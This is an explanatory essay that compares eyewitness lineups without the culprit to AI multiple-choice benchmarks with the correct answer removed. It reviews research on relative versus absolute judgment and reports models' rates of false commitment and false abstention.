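# What police lineups without the culprit teach about testing AI on questions with no right option

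## Lineups without the culprit and questions without the right answer

A police lineup tests the memory of a witness to a crime. The police show the witness a suspect among several fillers, who are people known to be innocent. Most lineups now use photographs. The witness can pick the suspect, pick a filler, or decide that none of them is the culprit, which psychologists call a lineup rejection.

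Sometimes the police suspect the wrong person and the lineup doesn't contain the culprit, so the witness's only correct response is to reject everyone in it. Psychologists have studied how witnesses respond to such lineups since the 1970s, mostly by staging crimes. Much more recently, researchers have begun testing AI language models (the systems behind chatbots) on multiple-choice questions that leave out the right answer. Both tests require the witness or model to notice that none of the options is right. Whether the lineup research applies to AI testing depends on how similar the two tests are.

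### How a lineup works

Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues (2026) describe the case of Porcha Woodruff in *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images*. Facial recognition software searched for a face from surveillance video and returned an old booking photograph of Woodruff. Police put a different picture of her, from an old driver's licence, into a lineup of six photographs, the usual number in the United States. The victim picked it, and police arrested Woodruff, who had been eight months pregnant at the time of the crime. The victim had not mentioned a pregnancy when describing the culprit, and the charges were later dropped.

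Woodruff's lineup was target-absent, meaning that it did not contain the culprit. A target-present lineup does. Each kind allows three responses, so there are six possible outcomes. *Experimental validation of a multinomial processing tree model* (Winter, Menne and colleagues, 2022) sets them out much as follows.

| Witness's response | Culprit present | Culprit absent |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the suspect | Correct identification | False identification of an innocent suspect |
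| Picks a filler | Filler pick (error) | Filler pick (error) |
| Rejects the lineup | Wrong rejection | Correct rejection |

The two errors in the right-hand column have very different consequences. Pennekamp, Ramey and colleagues (2026) explain in *Does visual attention to diagnostic facial features predict eyewitness identification accuracy?* that a filler pick is relatively harmless because nobody will arrest a person already known to be innocent. An innocent suspect who is picked may be arrested, because the witness seems to have confirmed what the police already suspected.

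We cannot tell from real cases how often each outcome occurs. A filler pick is immediately recognizable as a mistake, but a suspect pick or a rejection looks the same whether the suspect is guilty or innocent. Wells, Small and colleagues (1998), in *Eyewitness Identification Procedures*, examined the first 40 people in the United States whom DNA evidence cleared after conviction, and found that in 36 of the cases at least one eyewitness had falsely identified the person. That figure is a share of proven wrongful convictions. Estimating how often witnesses who pick a suspect are wrong would also require a comparable count of correct picks, which nobody has made.

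That requires knowing in advance whether the suspect is guilty, which experimenters know because they stage the crime. In the first experiment by Winter and colleagues, 742 people watched a video in which four actors playing football hooligans attacked a fan of a rival club. Each person then saw four lineups of six photographs. Two of the lineups each included one of the attackers. In the other two, the suspect was a similar-looking actor from a parallel version of the video that the participant had not seen. The experimenters could therefore assign every decision to the correct cell of the table.

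The American Psychology-Law Society based its lineup guidelines on findings from experiments of this kind. It issued the first set in a 1998 paper by Wells and colleagues and an expanded set in 2020. Under the current guidelines, police should interview the witness as soon as possible after the crime, and write down their grounds for suspecting someone before putting that person in a lineup. The fillers should fit the witness's description of the culprit. The officer running the lineup should not know which member is the suspect, and should warn the witness that the culprit may not be there. The witness should state their confidence right away, and police should record everything on video from the instructions to that statement. Police should avoid showing the same suspect to the same witness twice, and avoid "showups", in which the witness sees one person alone. The recommendations on fillers,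 the uninformed officer, the warning and the confidence statement date from 1998, and the others were added in 2020. According to the society's press release on Newswise, the confidence statement now applies whether or not the witness identifies the suspect.

A 1967 memorandum from Clark County, Nevada, which Wells and colleagues count as the earliest published set of recommendations, recommended only that officers say nothing suggesting that the suspect was in the lineup. The later guidelines recommend an explicit warning. The rule about written grounds applies earlier and should reduce the number of lineups built around an innocent person. Argueta and colleagues point to a new Indiana law that applies the same idea to cases like Woodruff's by barring police from holding a lineup based on a facial recognition match alone.

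### Questions with the right answer taken out

Multiple-choice tests are a standard way to compare AI models because a program can mark them. They rest on the assumption that one of the options is correct. Kim and Jung (2026) observe in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* that this assumption can fail in use, when a person or a search system gives a model a list of candidates that are all wrong. A question deliberately written with no correct option is an answer-absent item, and an ordinary question is an answer-present item. The wrong options are distractors. A model makes a false commitment when it chooses a distractor on an answer-absent item, and a false abstention when it declines to choose on an answer-present item.

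Suppose the question is "What is 6 × 7?" and the options are 36, 42, 48 and 54. A tester can remove the 42 in three ways.

The simplest method is to delete the right answer, leaving 36, 48 and 54. Kim and Jung did this to the mathematics questions of MMLU-Pro, a widely used test with ten options per question, and told the model that it could answer ABSTAIN instead of choosing. Deletion needs no new writing, but the shorter list can reveal that an option was removed. For this reason, Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, kept the number of options constant when they removed answers from ordinary items.

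A tester can also fill the gap with another wrong number, say 49, so that the list keeps its length and nothing about it looks odd. This method most closely matches the target-absent lineup, where an innocent person takes the culprit's place. *Wait, that's not an option* (Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues, 2024) used essentially this design with only two options. Its control items paired a right answer with a wrong one, and its test items paired two wrong ones, such as 1 and 4 for "What is 0+0?" The test deliberately included no option for rejecting both answers. A model passed if it pointed out that neither option was right or gave the correct answer anyway. The drawback of the method is that somebody must find the substitute, and a silly substitute makes the test easy. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) therefore has two kinds of list with no right choice, one drawn at random from elsewhere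 in the dataset and one made of the question's own distractors.

The third way is to replace 42 with "none of the above". Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025), in *None of the Others*, rewrote thousands of exam questions this way, using the words "None of the other answers". This is logically a different test, because the list again contains a correct option. A model can reach it by elimination and never has to answer outside the listed options. It can also miss it for a reason that has little to do with judgment. Such phrases are common in exams but seldom correct, and Sánchez Salido and colleagues think that models probably learned this pattern in training. Some models did worse than random guessing.

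Testers can also add "none of the above" as an extra option and leave the right answer in place, which tests for the opposite error. *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) reports results for both versions, using models that read images as well as text. On a set of bird photographs, InternVL 2.5-8B's accuracy fell from 61.4% to 55.7% when the extra option appeared alongside the right answer.

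None of the three methods works on every question. "Which of these planets is the largest?" has a right answer whichever planets remain on the list. In mathematics, deleting 1/2 still leaves a right answer if 0.5 is also an option. Kim and Jung filtered out questions that still had a right answer and kept 1,118. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (2025) describes a screening step that checks whether "None of the above" can properly replace the answer to each question.

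The format also affects the result a good deal, so a rate of false commitment means little without a description of the format that produced it. Eltahir and colleagues merged the options of five questions about one passage into a single list, deleted two of the right answers, and told models that a question might have no answer. They then asked the same questions in the ordinary multiple-choice format, with "none of these" printed among the options. Qwen3-32B answered 99% of the unanswerable questions in the first format and 52% in the second, but its false abstentions rose from zero to 11%. The merged list is longer and has more plausible wrong answers, so the printed option may not account for the whole improvement.

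Góral and colleagues use "refusal" to mean that a model declines to pick a wrong option. In most writing on AI safety, the word means turning down a harmful request, such as one for help with a weapon. A model could be very good at one kind of refusal and very bad at the other.

### Where the comparison holds and where it breaks

Lineup researchers compared lineups to exams long before anyone tested a language model. The 1998 guidelines call the fillers "distractors", a term also used for the wrong options on a multiple-choice test. *Unfair lineups make witnesses more likely to confuse innocent and guilty suspects* (Colloff, Wade and Strange, 2016) describes relative judgment, a long-standing explanation of mistaken picks, by likening the witness to a student who chooses whichever option looks most like the right answer.

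One experiment with people comes close to combining the two tests. In *Using the regulation of accuracy to study performance*, Luna and Martín-Luengo (2017) showed 68 students a film clip of a bank robbery and asked 28 questions about it, each with five options. For half the questions, they replaced the right answer with another wrong one. If the robber wore latex gloves, for example, the options might be cotton, leather, woollen, rubber and work gloves. The students were told to imagine that the questions came from a policeman who did not know what had happened, so sometimes all the options would be wrong. They had to mark an option but could then withhold it. They withheld more often, and felt less sure, when the right answer was missing. Even so, of the 361 answers that students reported as a single choice with complete confidence, 28% were to questions with no right option.

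No study appears to have connected lineups with tests of AI models in this way. The two literatures have developed separately and draw on different sources. Góral and colleagues took their central concept, reflective judgment, from developmental psychology, while Kim and Jung based their scoring on engineering research on when a recognition system should reject an input. Researchers have shown lineup photographs to facial recognition software, but those studies test how well the software matches faces.

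A target-absent lineup has three possible outcomes, because picking the innocent suspect counts differently from picking a filler. An answer-absent item has only two, because Kim and Jung penalise all the remaining options equally. If 30 of 100 witnesses pick somebody from a six-person lineup without the culprit, and their picks are spread evenly, five have identified the innocent suspect and 25 have picked fillers. A model's rate of false commitment should be compared with the 30% who picked anybody. The 5% who picked the suspect is the figure that matters most to a court, but using it here would make witnesses look six times as careful as they are.

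Researchers can also collect far more evidence from each model than from each witness. A witness remembers one event and usually makes only one decision in a lineup experiment, so Colloff and colleagues needed 8,925 people to fill eight experimental conditions. Kim and Jung could ask the same model more than a thousand questions three times over, with the right answer present and with it removed. That gave them ample data to estimate separately how well the model tells the two kinds of question apart and how cautious it is. They could also restrict the analysis to questions the model had answered correctly every time in the original form, so that ignorance could not explain why it chose a wrong option when the right one was removed. Lineup researchers have no good equivalent, because a witness who has already picked the culprit out of one lineup brings that experience to the next. But even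 many thousands of answers from one model are evidence about only that model, whereas the 8,925 witnesses are a sample of people.

A model may also be able to work out the missing answer. Anyone who can multiply knows that 42 should be on the list, and can reject the list for that reason. The students in the robbery experiment did something similar on 16% of the questions whose right option was gone, using a space provided for answers they were certain of but could not find. A witness cannot work out a face this way, and has to reject a lineup by finding that every face shown fits the memory too poorly, which is harder to be sure of. The lineup is therefore a better guide to questions where a model has to recognise an answer than to questions where it can calculate one.

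What the chooser has learned to expect also matters. Luna and Martín-Luengo told their students that the answer might be missing, partly to counter the usual expectation that a multiple-choice question includes it. A model may expect this much more strongly, having trained on a lot of exam material that always listed an answer. It may also have already seen the same question with its answer, which no witness has. Sánchez Salido and colleagues looked for signs of this by comparing a public test with an unpublished one. Replacing the right answer with "None of the other answers" reduced models' accuracy by an average of 57% on the public test and 50% on the private one. Memorised answers would produce a gap in this direction, but the gap is small compared with the losses themselves, so most of the difficulty must have another cause.

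## Why witnesses pick someone when the culprit is absent

Many witnesses pick somebody from a lineup that doesn't contain the culprit. The explanation that dominated research for about thirty years comes from the psychologist Gary Wells, who distinguished two ways of deciding in *Psychology of Lineup Identifications* (1984). A witness making an absolute judgment picks a face only if it matches memory well enough by itself, while one making a relative judgment picks whoever in the lineup looks most like the culprit.

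A witness can pick whoever looks most like the culprit compared with the rest of the lineup, which is called relative judgment, or compare each person separately with their memory. When the culprit is in the lineup, both methods usually lead to the same person, because nobody else resembles the memory as closely. When the culprit is missing, somebody still looks more like the culprit than the rest do. *Decision Processes in Eyewitness Identification* (Moreland, 2015) quotes Wells's point that a witness using relative judgment never has a reason to pick nobody. Relative judgment would therefore add false identifications without helping to catch anyone guilty.

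According to Clark, Erickson and Breneman (2010), in *Probative Value of Absolute and Relative Judgments in Eyewitness Identification*, Wells's idea of relative judgment grew out of two early experiments rather than a theory of memory. One tested slanted instructions, and the other tested fillers who looked unlike the suspect. Both practices increased false identifications with little or no increase in correct ones, and relative judgment would explain why.

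### Removing the culprit

In 1993 Wells published a more direct test. The Association for Psychological Science's *Injecting Science Into Police Lineups* describes how the researchers staged a crime separately for each of 200 witnesses and warned them all that the culprit might not be in the lineup. Half saw six photographs, including the culprit's. The other half saw the same lineup with the culprit's photograph removed and not replaced, much like deleting 42 from the options for 6 × 7. Wells and colleagues reprint the results for each lineup member.

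| Witness's response | Culprit present | Culprit removed |
|---|---|---|
| Picked the culprit | 54% | not possible |
| Picked the filler in position 2 | 13% | 38% |
| Picked one of the other four fillers | 12% | 30% |
| Rejected the lineup | 21% | 32% |

When the culprit was in the lineup, 54% of witnesses picked the culprit, 25% picked a filler and 21% picked nobody. Wells reasoned that if witnesses truly recognised the culprit, that 54% should pick nobody once the culprit was removed, raising rejections to 75%. Rejections rose only to 32%, while filler picks rose to 68%, so about four-fifths of the people who would have picked the culprit apparently picked someone else instead. Wells and colleagues called this perhaps the best evidence for relative judgment.

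The witnesses were not guessing, because the filler in position 2 gained 25 of the 43 percentage points that moved to fillers. He had already attracted the most mistaken picks when the culprit was there, probably because he looked the most like the culprit. The 68% is not a rate of false identification, because the shortened lineup contained only fillers and no innocent suspect.

Clark and Davey (2005) examined this shift from the culprit to the fillers again in *The Target-to-Foils Shift in Simultaneous and Sequential Lineups*. If witnesses shift to a filler because they compare the faces, showing the faces one at a time should make fewer of them shift. In two experiments, the shift was just as large when faces were shown one at a time. Either witnesses still compare faces they see separately, or comparison doesn't cause the shift.

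### The rules as formulas

Writing out the rules makes it easier to see what we can learn from the removal experiment. B is how strongly the best-matching face matches the witness's memory, and N is how strongly the next best does. The thresholds are c and d, and w is a weight between 0 and 1.

- Absolute rule: pick the best match if B > c.
- Relative rule: pick the best match if B − N > d.
- Mixed rule: pick the best match if w × B + (1 − w) × (B − N) > c.

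These rules follow the versions that Clark and colleagues used. The mixed rule is purely absolute when w = 1 and purely relative when w = 0. Wells's original description of relative judgment had no threshold, so a witness following it would pick someone from every lineup. Real witnesses often reject lineups, as 32% did in the removal experiment, so a workable relative rule needs a minimum lead.

Suppose the best match in a target-absent lineup scores 0.60 and the next best scores 0.40. A witness with an absolute threshold of 0.70 rejects the lineup. A witness who requires a lead of 0.15 picks the best match, because it leads by 0.20. But a witness with an absolute threshold of 0.50 picks the same person regardless of the lead.

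Now put back a culprit who scores 0.80, so that the 0.60 filler becomes the next best.

| Rule | Culprit present (0.80, then 0.60) | Culprit removed (0.60, then 0.40) |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute, threshold 0.70 | Picks the culprit | Rejects |
| Absolute, threshold 0.50 | Picks the culprit | Picks a filler |
| Relative, required lead 0.15 | Picks the culprit | Picks a filler |
| Mixed, equal weights, threshold 0.45 | Picks the culprit (0.50) | Rejects (0.40) |

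The witness with the lenient absolute threshold makes the same choices in both lineups as the witness using the relative rule. If the culprit and a filler both pass the threshold, the witness picks the culprit when he is there and the filler when he isn't. A shift to fillers therefore does not by itself prove relative judgment. The prediction of 75% rejections holds only if the absolute threshold is so strict that only the culprit can pass it.

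*Conducting an Eyewitness Lineup* (Gronlund, Mickes and colleagues, 2015) makes this objection and reports that Clark and Gronlund tested it by computer simulation. The simulated witnesses used only an absolute rule, yet their choices came close to Wells's percentages, including the shift to fillers. Wells's experiment therefore can't show whether the real witnesses used an absolute or a relative rule. The same ambiguity arises when any person or AI picks a wrong option after the right one is removed.

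### When comparing faces increases errors

Even if witnesses do compare faces, doing so may not make their identifications less accurate. Clark and colleagues studied this with WITNESS, a computer model of memory and choice in which the researcher sets the decision rule and so knows which rule produced each response.

The model represents the culprit as a list of 100 numerical features. The simulated witness remembers each feature correctly with a set probability, and otherwise stores a random value. The other people in the lineup share a set proportion of the culprit's features. To measure how strongly each lineup member matches the witness's memory, the program multiplies that person's features by the corresponding features in memory and averages the products. It then applies one of the rules. Clark and colleagues ran 6,000 simulated witnesses for each result and varied the threshold from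 very strict to very lenient. This let them compare how often witnesses picked the culprit under each rule when both rules led them to pick the innocent suspect equally often.

How the two rules compared depended heavily on how the fillers were chosen. In most laboratory experiments, the fillers are the same people whether the suspect is guilty or innocent. Under typical settings for such lineups, the rules hardly differed when thresholds were lenient. At a false identification rate of 12.3%, the culprit was identified 54.9% of the time with the absolute rule and 53.8% with the relative rule. The absolute rule did better when thresholds were strict. At a false identification rate of 2.8%, the culprit was identified 22.3% of the time with the absolute rule and 15.4% with the relative rule.

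The ranking of the rules reversed under other settings. Relative rules generally did better when simulated witnesses had fairly accurate memories, especially if the innocent suspect looked very much like the culprit. The absolute rule did better when memory was poor and the fillers closely resembled the culprit.

The mixed rule is equivalent to picking the best match, B, if B > c + (1 − w) × N, where N is the next-best match. A witness who compares faces is therefore using a standard that rises and falls with N. This can help because everyone in the lineup resembles the culprit to some extent, so a memory that happens to match one face strongly tends to match the others strongly too. Subtracting N removes some of that shared variation, and the benefit is larger when the memory is accurate. But the next-best match is usually weaker when the culprit is absent, so the standard falls in the lineups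 where the witness should pick nobody.

Police usually choose fillers who look like their suspect, and in that case the simulations consistently favoured the absolute rule. Suppose the guilty suspect scores 0.80 and fillers chosen to resemble him score up to 0.60. An innocent suspect scores 0.60, but his fillers are chosen to resemble him instead of the culprit, and score at most 0.40. Both suspects lead by 0.20, so a witness can distinguish them only by considering the match itself, as the absolute rule requires. If the innocent suspect had stood among the original fillers, he would have had no lead, and a witness using the relative rule would not have picked him.

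Clark and colleagues concluded that the worry about relative judgment still applies to the lineups police normally build. It is weaker for lineups that follow the psychologists' guidelines, because fillers chosen to fit the witness's description would be much the same no matter who the suspect was, as they are in the laboratory.

Absolute judgment's advantage may also matter only when the alternative is purely relative judgment. Gronlund and colleagues describe a further analysis of the settings that had most favoured absolute judgment. A rule that gave 75% of the weight to the best match's lead over the next best and 25% to the match itself performed almost as well as a purely absolute rule, and only a purely relative rule did clearly worse. Changing the weight had much the same effect as changing the threshold, so one could seldom tell from a witness's choices alone how much the witness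 had relied on comparing faces.

### Telling witnesses which rule to use

Moreland tested the prediction on people. In an online experiment, 2,956 participants watched a staged robbery at a cash machine, with the robber in full view for about five seconds, and then played Tetris for five minutes. Next, they picked the person in a six-person lineup who best matched their memory. Half were told to identify that person only if the match was good enough, and the rest only if it was sufficiently better than anyone else's. For some of the lineups without the robber, Moreland chose fillers who resembled the innocent suspect. The simulations had clearly favoured absolute judgment for lineups of this kind.

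The results leaned slightly the other way. Moreland measured accuracy with d′, which is zero when witnesses cannot tell guilty suspects from innocent ones. In those lineups, d′ was 0.50 with the relative instruction and 0.35 with the absolute one, a difference small enough to be due to chance. *Relative Vs. Absolute Judgment Strategies in Lineup Decision Making* (Baldassari, Mah and Lindsay, 2019) reports four experiments that also found similar rates of correct and false identification whichever strategy people were told to use.

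However, telling witnesses how to decide may not change how they do it. Moreland's witnesses had already looked across all six faces to choose the best match before they learned which rule to apply. Clark and colleagues had warned that an experiment was unlikely to switch every witness from one rule to the other, and that a partial switch could easily produce no visible difference. These experiments are therefore better evidence that telling witnesses not to compare doesn't help than that the theory is wrong.

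### The remaining evidence for relative judgment

Defenders have always relied on more than the removal experiment. Wells and colleagues also cite the effects of warning witnesses that the culprit may be absent and of showing faces one at a time, along with several other findings.

A "blank" lineup contains only fillers. In Wells's 1984 study, 192 students saw a staged crime, and some were shown a blank lineup before the real one. Those who rejected the blank lineup were far less likely to make a false identification afterwards. Wells saw this as a way to screen out people who rely on relative judgment. It would also screen out people with lenient absolute thresholds, since someone who accepts one weak match will probably accept another.

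Witnesses' own accounts also fit the theory. People who described comparing faces to eliminate them made more false identifications than people who said that a face "just popped out". But a good memory could produce both the feeling of instant recognition and the correct answer, so comparison may not have caused the errors.

A 1993 experiment by Wells, Rydell and Seelau is stronger evidence against the idea that witnesses judge each face against an absolute threshold. In some target-absent lineups everyone fitted the general description of the culprit, and in others only one innocent person did. Witnesses picked somebody equally often from both kinds, but they were much more likely to pick a particular innocent person who fitted the description, and more confident about it, when he was the only one who did. If they were using an absolute threshold, they should have picked somebody more often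 when everyone fitted, because more faces could have passed.

Critics accept many of these findings but think the theory had too much influence on how psychologists interpreted them. Gronlund and colleagues argue that a theory is most likely to distort research when it exists only in words and has no competitor, and that both were true of relative-judgment theory. Its supporters first expected that discouraging relative judgment would reduce false identifications with almost no loss of correct ones. Later experiments often found that both fell. Supporters then predicted only that false identifications would fall proportionally more. Because nobody had written the theory as a formula, it was hard to tell whether their prediction had changed.

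The early results were also unusually favourable. Gronlund and colleagues compared the first study of each of four recommended lineup reforms with all the studies published up to 2011. Supporters thought these reforms worked partly by reducing relative judgment. On average, the reforms raised d′ by 0.81 in the first studies but left it essentially unchanged (−0.02) across all of them. This seriously weakens the claim that discouraging comparison makes witnesses more accurate. It is weaker evidence about whether witnesses compare, because the simulations show that comparison can be harmless.

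Some critics go further and argue that comparing faces helps. If everyone in the lineup has a beard, a witness who sees them together can learn to ignore the beard and focus on features that differ. Mah (2020), in *Improving lineup effectiveness through manipulation of eyewitness judgment strategies*, presents this idea, the diagnostic-feature-detection hypothesis, as the main rival to Wells's account.

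### Tests that separate the rules

The formulas suggest that a lineup in which several innocent people closely resemble the culprit is a better test than removing the culprit. The best match is then strong, but its lead is small, so a witness using an absolute rule should be more inclined to pick someone, and a witness using a relative rule more inclined to reject the lineup. If the top two scores are 0.60 and 0.58, for example, the best match passes the absolute threshold of 0.50 but falls short of the required lead of 0.15.

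*Absolute-judgment models better predict eyewitness decision-making than do relative-judgment models* (Smith, Ying and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of this kind. Witnesses correctly rejected lineups more often when the members looked less like the culprit. They also rejected biased lineups, in which the suspect stands out, more often than fair ones. Both results fit absolute judgment and contradict relative judgment. The second result also conflicts with the 1993 finding that witnesses picked somebody equally often whether one person or everyone fitted the description. Smith and colleagues concluded that purely relative models were not viable, but rules that combine relative and absolute judgment remain possible.

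In the ensemble model, the witness judges how far a face stands out from the others. Meyer-Grant and Klauer (2022), in *Disentangling Different Aspects of Between-Item Similarity Unveils Evidence Against the Ensemble Model*, found evidence favouring a model in which the witness assesses each face separately. Other modelling of how filler similarity affects witnesses supports the ensemble idea, so the dispute continues.

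If Smith and colleagues are right, most witnesses who pick from a target-absent lineup have found a face that passes their own standard, which is too lenient for the memory they have, rather than simply settling for the best face available. One of their results did fit relative judgment. Witnesses who picked the suspect were more confident when the lineup was biased than when it was fair, so a face that stands out may make people surer of a choice even if it doesn't make them more likely to choose.

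## What AI models do when the right answer is removed

AI models also pick wrong options when the right one is missing, and they did so very often in early tests. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option*, used questions from a medical exam and from MMLU, a knowledge test covering 57 subjects. They kept only the questions that a model answered correctly in every order of the options, so that a preference for a position such as option A could not explain its success. They then replaced the right answer with "None of the above". GPT-4o chose it on about 60% of the questions, and the much smaller LLaMA 3 8B on about 20%. Wang and colleagues suggested that models treat several options as partly correct and choose whichever seems least wrong.

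*None of the Above, Less of the Right* reports results for 28 models after the same replacement. Their average accuracy on MMLU questions fell from 73.8% to 35.0%, and most models lost between 30 and 50 percentage points. The loss depended heavily on the subject, with accuracy falling by 18% in college mathematics and by 66% in business ethics. The paper's introduction cites Wells on witnesses who pick someone when they should pick nobody, but the experiments use nothing from lineup research.

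Losses varied widely around the 57% average that Sánchez Salido and colleagues found on MMLU. DeepSeek-R1-70B's accuracy fell only from 72% to 60%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 86% to 40%. GPT-3.5 Turbo dropped from 66% to 9%, well below the 25% expected from guessing. The two models trained to reason at length, DeepSeek-R1-70B and o3-mini, lost the least. *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern on 68 medical questions. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 93% to 84% and o3-mini from 96% to 79%, while Llama-3.3-70B fell from 81% to 43%.

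Most of these figures combine two kinds of failure. A model may pick a wrong option because it cannot produce the right answer, or because it can but still does not reject all the options.

### Questions the models had already answered correctly

Kim and Jung separated the two by asking each of their 1,118 mathematics questions three times in its ordinary form and three times with the right option deleted. When the right option was missing, they offered the model 4 points for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for ABSTAIN, and told it to abstain if none of the choices was correct. No remaining option could earn the 4 points, but they mentioned the reward anyway so that the scoring rule would not reveal that the right answer was missing.

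The correct-conditioned analysis counts only the questions that a model answered correctly in all three ordinary runs. Suppose a model chooses 42 for 6 × 7 in all three, then chooses 48 when 42 is removed. It had already found the right answer, so its mistake was failing to reject the list. If it had also chosen 48 in an ordinary run, the later mistake might come from being unable to solve the problem, so the analysis leaves that question out. GPT-5 answered 1,080 questions correctly in all three runs, and GPT-4.1-nano answered 726.

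| Model | Accuracy with the right answer listed | False commitments, all questions | False commitments, questions always answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 91.4% | 11.0% | 8.6% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 96.2% | 9.9% | 9.1% |
| GPT-5 | 98.3% | 11.6% | 10.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 97.5% | 14.4% | 12.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 96.5% | 16.2% | 13.6% |
| GPT-5-nano | 94.1% | 18.9% | 15.5% |
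| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.7% | 20.7% | 19.4% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 95.3% | 31.0% | 27.6% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 78.1% | 52.2% | 45.5% |

The last two columns are close for most models, so few of the wrong picks came from not knowing the right answer. GPT-5 made about 130 false commitments per run, about 110 of them on questions it had always answered correctly. It did much worse on the other 38 questions, picking an option on about half of them, but this added only about 20 false commitments.

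A model's accuracy on ordinary questions is a poor guide to how often it will pick a wrong option when the right one is removed. Claude Sonnet 5 was almost as accurate as GPT-5 but made false commitments nearly twice as often. Kim and Jung warn against ranking models by the last column, because each model's figure comes from a different set of questions. This is a problem for GPT-4.1-nano, whose set is much smaller, but it hardly affects the comparison between GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5, whose sets must share at least nine-tenths of the 1,118 questions.

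Qwen3-8B's low rate is less trustworthy because the analysis excludes incomplete responses, which made up about 6% of its responses when the right answer was listed and 21% when it was missing. In some of them, the model may still have been looking for the missing answer when it reached the length limit.

Answering correctly three times also doesn't quite prove that a model knows the answer. It might choose the tenth option each time because it finds the other nine implausible. Eltahir and colleagues estimated how much models gain from elimination by testing them on the merged lists with all the right answers left in. Ruling out a question's own three distractors then no longer leaves only the answer. On questions about long passages, accuracy fell by 24 percentage points for Qwen2.5-7B but only 3 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The length of the lists didn't cause the drop, because when they filled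 equally long lists with answers to unrelated questions, every language model scored at least as well as in the ordinary format. Elimination therefore probably distorts the last column of the table less for strong models than for weak ones, which may have reached more of their correct answers that way.

### Other subjects and newer models

Mathematics is probably an easy case, because a model can work out the missing answer. The models in the table wrote out their reasoning before answering. When Kim and Jung asked for the answer alone, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's rate on questions it had always answered correctly rose from 13.6% to 69.5%. GPT-5-mini's rate barely changed, probably because it reasons internally before it replies.

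Kim and Jung also tested two models on 340 MMLU questions from many subjects. On questions it had always answered correctly, GPT-5-mini made false commitments 42.2% of the time, compared with 12.8% in mathematics. Qwen3-8B's rates were 32.7% and 8.6%. The two sets of questions differ in more than subject, but the difference in the number of options should have made the MMLU rates lower, because the deletion left only three wrong options to accept, compared with nine in the mathematics test. The higher MMLU rates also fit the results from the 28 models tested earlier, which had much larger losses in business ethics than in mathematics.

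Kim and Jung tested the August 2025 version of GPT-5 at a low reasoning setting, so newer models may do better. Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.8 Flash are among the newest models with comparable results. Eltahir and colleagues tested them with extended reasoning switched off. They deleted the right answer from questions about long passages and told the models to write "none" if it was missing. Gemini 3.8 Flash picked a wrong option 12% of the time, Gemini 3.6 Flash 17%, and the older and smaller Qwen3-8B 98%.

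With merged lists, Gemini 3.8 Flash's rate of false commitment was 17% on the passages and 38% on GPQA, a harder test of graduate-level science. These rates include questions the model could not have answered anyway. But it answered 81% of the GPQA questions correctly when the merged list included the answer, so lack of knowledge could explain at most about half of the 38%.

Its low rate on the passages may partly reflect caution, since it also declined to answer 20% of the questions whose right answer was still in the merged list. Kim and Jung never offered ABSTAIN when the right answer was present, so their results can't rule out the same explanation for any model they tested.

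Some AI models always pick an option, even when none is correct. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (October 2026) covers three "decision models", which give each listed option a probability instead of writing text. The probabilities have to add up to 1, so some option gets the highest probability however bad they all are. Two of the models, Jev and Liquid d1, picked an option from every list that contained no correct choice. The third, GPT-6 Luna Decisions, can refuse a question.

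### Why models pick a wrong option

Some of these picks may be correct because the questions are faulty. Kim and Jung started with 1,237 mathematics questions and excluded 119 of them. They dropped 47 because the official answer appeared wrong and 72 because another option might be right. Excluding these lowered the rates by only 2 to 5 percentage points on questions always answered correctly. Faulty questions could explain the rest of GPT-5's wrong picks only if the check missed about as many as it caught. Mathematicians could settle this by checking just the options that models picked.

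Faulty questions could have distorted the older results more. Sánchez Salido and colleagues used an automatic search to exclude questions with options such as "all of the above" and kept 95% of MMLU. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* screened more strictly and found replacing the right answer suitable for about 73% of questions in science, technology and mathematics and 50% in the social sciences. One rejected question was about the name for an unborn animal that has developed its basic structure. Without "a fetus" on the list, "an embryo" becomes a defensible answer. But the effect remained when Bedi and colleagues had a clinician check 100 altered questions and used only the 68 that passed. All six models still did worse on them.

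A bias against the phrase "none of the above" may well have lowered some of the scores too, though not in Kim and Jung's experiment, which never used the phrase. In *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, the image model Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose "None of the above" on only 3.2% of the bird questions where that was the right answer. Guessing among the four options would have given 25%.

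Most models don't seem to avoid "None of the above" altogether. If they did, replacing a wrong option with it should make a question easier, because there would be one fewer wrong option they might choose. But all 28 models in *None of the Above, Less of the Right* did worse after that change, with average accuracy falling from 73.8% to 67.4%. Rewording the option didn't help GPT-4o-mini, which chose "None of the above" on 48% of the questions where that was the correct answer, and "Answer not found" on 38%.

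The best test of distrust is to keep the questions the same and change only how the model can decline. Eltahir and colleagues did this with their passage questions. All eleven models made fewer false commitments when "none" was a printed option than when only the instructions allowed it, whereas distrust would have led them to make more.

Sánchez Salido and colleagues emphasise memorised answers, and Bedi and colleagues conclude that models match familiar patterns instead of reasoning. A model that has only learned which answer goes with a question has nothing to match once that answer is gone. The evidence for memorisation is mixed. Losses were somewhat larger on the public test than on the private one, as we would expect if models had memorised answers. We would also expect smaller losses on translated questions, which a model is less likely to have seen, but the average loss was slightly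 larger in translation on both tests: 58.4% against 56.9% on MMLU, and 50.2% against 49.8% on the private exam. Sánchez Salido and colleagues still count their translation results as signs of memorisation, mainly because models were usually more accurate in a test's original language.

Changing the numbers in familiar questions would be a better test of memorisation. A tester could remove the right option from both the original and altered versions, counting only questions that the model answers correctly when that option is listed. If memorisation causes the wrong picks, the model should make more of them on the original versions.

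Models may also pick an option because the format asks them to choose. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *When No Answer Is Correct* that models that process video almost never point out that the answer is missing when the instructions don't suggest it might be. In Kim and Jung's test, however, the instructions said to abstain if no choice was correct, so a model that followed them would abstain whenever it detected that the answer was missing.

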